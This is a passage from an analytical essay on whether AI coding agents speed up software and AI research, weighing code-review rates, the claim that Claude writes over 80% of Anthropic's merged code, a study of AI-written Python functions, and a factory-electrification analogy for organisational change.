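Public code from AI developers shows a similar pattern in places. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. The review rate among "fleet operators" dropped below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so these developers already worked with less review than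 others. Laboratories keep their most important code private, and review of that code could be stricter or looser.

### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, but outsiders can't check this figure. It also doesn't measure how much the total amount of code has grown. An 80% share would mean five times as much code in total if engineers still wrote as much by hand as before, but agents may mostly be writing code that engineers would otherwise have written themselves.

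Public data suggest that AI's share of new code can be much larger than the resulting gain in output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a program trained to recognise AI-written functions in 30 million saved changes by 160,000 developers. The program classified 29% of new Python functions in the United States as AI-written. If all of these had been additional to what developers would have written anyway, output would have risen by 41%. The estimated rise was 3.6%. Those developers mostly used older tools than Anthropic's engineers do, so the gain at Anthropic is probably larger, but the share of code written by AI is a poor guide to its size.

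Anthropic's engineers estimate a fourfold gain, but their estimate could be wrong in the same way as the developers' estimates in METR's first trial. OpenAI's growing use of computing power for coding agents measures only an input to research. Forecasters need to know how much sooner the laboratories make discoveries, and neither the share of code nor the amount of computing power measures this.

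### A lasting bottleneck or a delay

The gap between code and releases may close as companies reorganise. Second Thoughts' *Discarding the Shaft-and-Belt Model of Software Development* compares the present with the arrival of electric motors. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to it. Electric motors were small enough to fit one to each machine, but the main benefit came when owners rebuilt factories on one level.

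By this argument, large teams and careful releases are software companies' equivalent of shafts and belts. Companies still need them because programs are expensive to write, so each program has to serve many users with different needs. If agents can write a small program for almost nothing, a department can have one made for itself and do without most of that organization. Such a program may never appear in an app store, so Demirer's count of releases would not include it. A reader of the essay objected that an online shop still needs one website for all its customers, and the same is true of banks and operating systems.

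Several observations could distinguish a delay from a lasting bottleneck. In Demirer's data, releases grew to 1.3 times their former level and saved changes to 2.8 times, a ratio of 46%. If slow reorganisation is the cause, the ratio should rise among developers who have used agents longest, and new companies organised around agents should do better than old ones. If people's judgement is the limit, the ratio should stay low among both those developers and the new companies, and people should spend less time coding and more time deciding what to build and checking the result.

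The company with the 2x mandate has already reorganised to let many changes through without human review, so its failure rates would also be informative. If unreviewed changes cause no more failures over the following years than reviewed ones, the company could do without human review. Otherwise, it will have to bring reviewers back or accept worse software.

For forecasts about the next few years, a delay can matter as much as a permanent limit. Factories took most of the period from 1880 to 1930 to switch to electricity. AI laboratories can probably reorganise faster, since they build the tools themselves and can use research results without waiting for customers. They would still have to wait for experiments to finish, however well they organised their agents.
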